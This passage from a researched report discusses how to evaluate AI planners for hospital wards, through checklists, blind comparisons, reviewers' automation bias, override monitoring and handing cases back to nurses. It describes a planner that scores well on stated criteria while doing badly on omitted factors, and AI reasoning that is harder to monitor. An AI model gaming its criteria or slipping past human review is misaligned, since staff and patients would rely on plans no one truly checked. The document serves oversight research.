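Experts can also write down what makes a plan good and score each plan against the list. *Domain-Specific Criteria to Direct and Evaluate Planning Systems*, a 1990s paper on military planning by Gil, Hoffman and Tate, lists 23 factors for judging plans to evacuate civilians, from overflight rights to medical care along the route. For logistics it concentrates on five: airports, seaports, communications, the number of support staff, and the date by which everyone would be in place. Each plan then got pluses and minuses in a comparison matrix.

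*Acquiring Criteria for Plan Quality Control*, by Drabble, Gil and Tate, describes using one program, O-Plan, to generate plans and another, EXPECT, to score them. Its example compares four plans for moving forces. The plan that needed the most support staff finished early and had better ports, while another needed few staff but finished last. A commander can see this trade-off at once and choose a plan.

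A checklist can score a plan for conditions nobody has faced, and a low score shows where the problem is. But it will miss anything the people who wrote it didn't think of. Drabble and colleagues recognised that experts' criteria depend heavily on the situation and that new ones can emerge, so EXPECT let experts add criteria as they went. For example, a labour ward's checklist might well include journey time and a confirmed bed but omit neonatal care until the first case involving a small baby.

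Gil and colleagues wanted to use the same criteria to guide the planner and to judge its plans. This is efficient, but if the criteria omit a factor, the evaluation can't detect that the planner ignored it. A planner that searches thousands of rosters for the best score may also find one that scores well but does badly on everything the criteria leave out, much as choosing stories by stated criteria lost some of what readers liked. A hospital could reduce this risk by withholding a few criteria from the planner and using them only for testing.

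### Human and machine plans side by side

In a blind comparison, experts judge whole plans without knowing which came from a machine, so they need no checklist. The best clinical example comes from radiotherapy, not from allocation between patients. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) had doctors compare machine-made and human-made plans for 100 men with prostate cancer. The program inferred each new plan from the most similar of 99 past patients' plans.

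Half of the 100 men had already had their treatment, so the doctors' choices made no difference to them. The other half were about to start, and would receive whichever plan the doctor chose:

| | Treatment already over | Treatment about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen over human plan | 83% | 61% |

The doctors were blind in both halves, so simple prejudice against machines can't explain the drop. In *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the hospital network UHN's own account, Dr Purdie, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors may judge differently when they feel patient care is at stake. They may have looked harder at the plans, or become more cautious about anything unusual. The human planners may also have made better plans for patients who were going to receive them, although neither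 account says so. Whatever the cause, approval in a simulation overstated how often doctors chose the machine's plan for a real patient.

The result was still good for the machine, which won most comparisons in both halves and cut the median planning time from 118 hours to 47. The hospital went on to use machine-made plans for most of its prostate patients. (McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from a company that sells radiotherapy software.)

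A blind comparison can show that a machine's plan is at least as acceptable as a person's in the conditions tested, but not that either plan is good. Reviewers who know more than the planner did can also spoil the comparison. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, uses a design that an allocation study could borrow. Reviewers see masked versions of what happened next, in an order randomised for each reviewer, along with only the evidence available at that point. They can also answer "cannot determine". On the labour ward, this would stop a reviewer from judging the transfer by how the baby fared.

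### Reviewers who defer

All of these tests except the driver's test and the checklist depend on a person noticing that a plan is bad. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

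Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An AI planner would build trust in the same way, through months of good plans on ordinary evenings, and could then produce a bad one when a pipe bursts.

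Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram experiment is an exception, though the radiologists had no real patients at risk.

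*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, also found little sign of deference. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors, so the result doesn't show whether the doctors would catch its rare mistakes.

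The most detailed study of doctors reviewing AI proposals comes from Google. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. An AI system interviewed each patient by text, then drafted notes, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced doctor could edit the drafts before approving the message or arranging a follow-up. In parallel, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same work as the AI under the same rules.

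The doctors approved 93.3% of the AI's messages, some after editing, and the same share of the nurses' and assistants' messages. But independent physicians rated the overall result well in 68.3% of the AI's cases and only 43.3% of the others, so the approval rates did not reflect a large difference in quality. The doctors' edits to the AI's notes lowered the quality of the diagnosis in 21.7% of scenarios and raised it in only 6.7%. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the setup was unfamiliar and probably understates what clinicians can do.

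Lay users have similar trouble judging plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some people using an AI agent for everyday tasks failed to notice that it had chosen an itinerary that broke the task's requirements. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that letting a model refine its plan could raise people's trust without making them better at judging whether the plan was right. Reviewers also cannot rely on the planner's written reasoning, which is an incomplete guide to its decision. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

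Experts can review AI output carefully, but it takes time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the content in 24 AI drafts but saved no time, because they still had to check everything. A hospital that buys a planner to save its charge nurses' time will be tempted to cut this checking.

Missed failures also weaken the $3/n$ bound. If reviewers notice only a share $d$ of bad plans, a clean run bounds the failure rate at about:

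$$\frac{3}{d\,n}$$

If reviewers caught every bad plan, finding none in 300 cases would put the failure rate below 1%. If they caught bad plans only as often as the very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions, the upper bound would be 2.2%. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate, it would be 5%.

Researchers can estimate $d$ by planting flawed plans among the real ones, either in a simulator or with a safeguard that stops anyone from carrying them out. The flaws have to be believable, unlike some of the bad advice in the Boston experiment. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control that has to be tested like any other. AISI notes that auditors who see almost entirely good work will find it hard to stay alert, and lists ways of countering this as an open research question.

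### Watching for overrides

Once a planner is in use, every change staff make to its plans is a small test result. The hospital should record what the planner proposed, what the nurse did and, if she has time, why. Suppose she changes 8% of plans in a normal month and 20% in the month after the pipe bursts. The planner is probably handling the new conditions badly, and the hospital can find this out within weeks without running simulator sessions.

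A low override rate is much harder to interpret. It could mean that the plans are good, that the nurse is too busy to change them, or that she has stopped checking them. To tell these apart, the hospital could have her decide a few randomly chosen cases each week before she sees the planner's proposal. If her own decisions match the planner's as often as they used to, but her overrides have halved, she may be deferring to it.

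An override doesn't prove that the planner was wrong. Overrides mostly helped in Allegheny County but made things worse in Kentucky and in Vedadi and colleagues' study. So a developer who retrains the planner on every override may teach it the staff's mistakes. It would be safer to treat overrides as cases to reflect on.

The dispute over lungs allocated out of the official order shows the same ambiguity. HRSA and the lung committee drew different conclusions from the same cases, and counting the cases couldn't settle who was right.

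Overrides also depend on staff keeping the skill to make them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the irony of automation, which is that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events that most need human skill. A charge nurse who has approved the planner's rosters for two years may no longer know what she would have done herself on a bad night. Her weekly blind decisions would give her some practice as well as providing a test.

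### Handing a case back

A planner can also pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. The simplest way is to set limits in advance. For example, if every training shift had at least six free rooms, the planner passes any shift with fewer to the charge nurse. A more flexible approach is to train several planners that fit the record equally well and hand over a case when they disagree, since the record can't show which of them is right.

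Vedadi and colleagues' system leaves all individual advice to patients to a doctor, regardless of its confidence. They also describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, which refers questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. Leaving a whole category of decisions to experts is easier to check, because a tester only has to see whether the system stayed within its limits. Referring individual questions saves more of the experts' time, but depends on the system correctly identifying the questions it can't answer.

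How well this works depends on both the planner and the charge nurse. Suppose that 50 evenings in 1,000 are unusual, and that the planner gets 40% of those wrong and 1% of the rest. Left alone, it makes about 30 mistakes. If it hands back 40 of the unusual evenings, along with 50 ordinary ones that look odd, it makes about 13 mistakes on the evenings it keeps. The nurse then has 90 evenings to plan, and the total falls only if she gets fewer than 17 of them wrong. She may not manage this if she has never seen such an evening either, or if the planner hands her the whole ward just as water starts coming through the ceiling.

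The planner will also fail to detect some changes because they don't alter its data on patients and rooms. For example, a city's cuts to home nursing don't change the chart of a patient about to go home, and a state's withdrawal of a ventilator rule doesn't change patients' scores. Staff therefore need to list the rules and outside services the planner depends on and make someone responsible for pausing the planner when one of them changes. When a case does come back to a nurse, the planner can still set out the free rooms, the staff on duty and several possible plans, but it should probably not recommend one until she has made her own choice.
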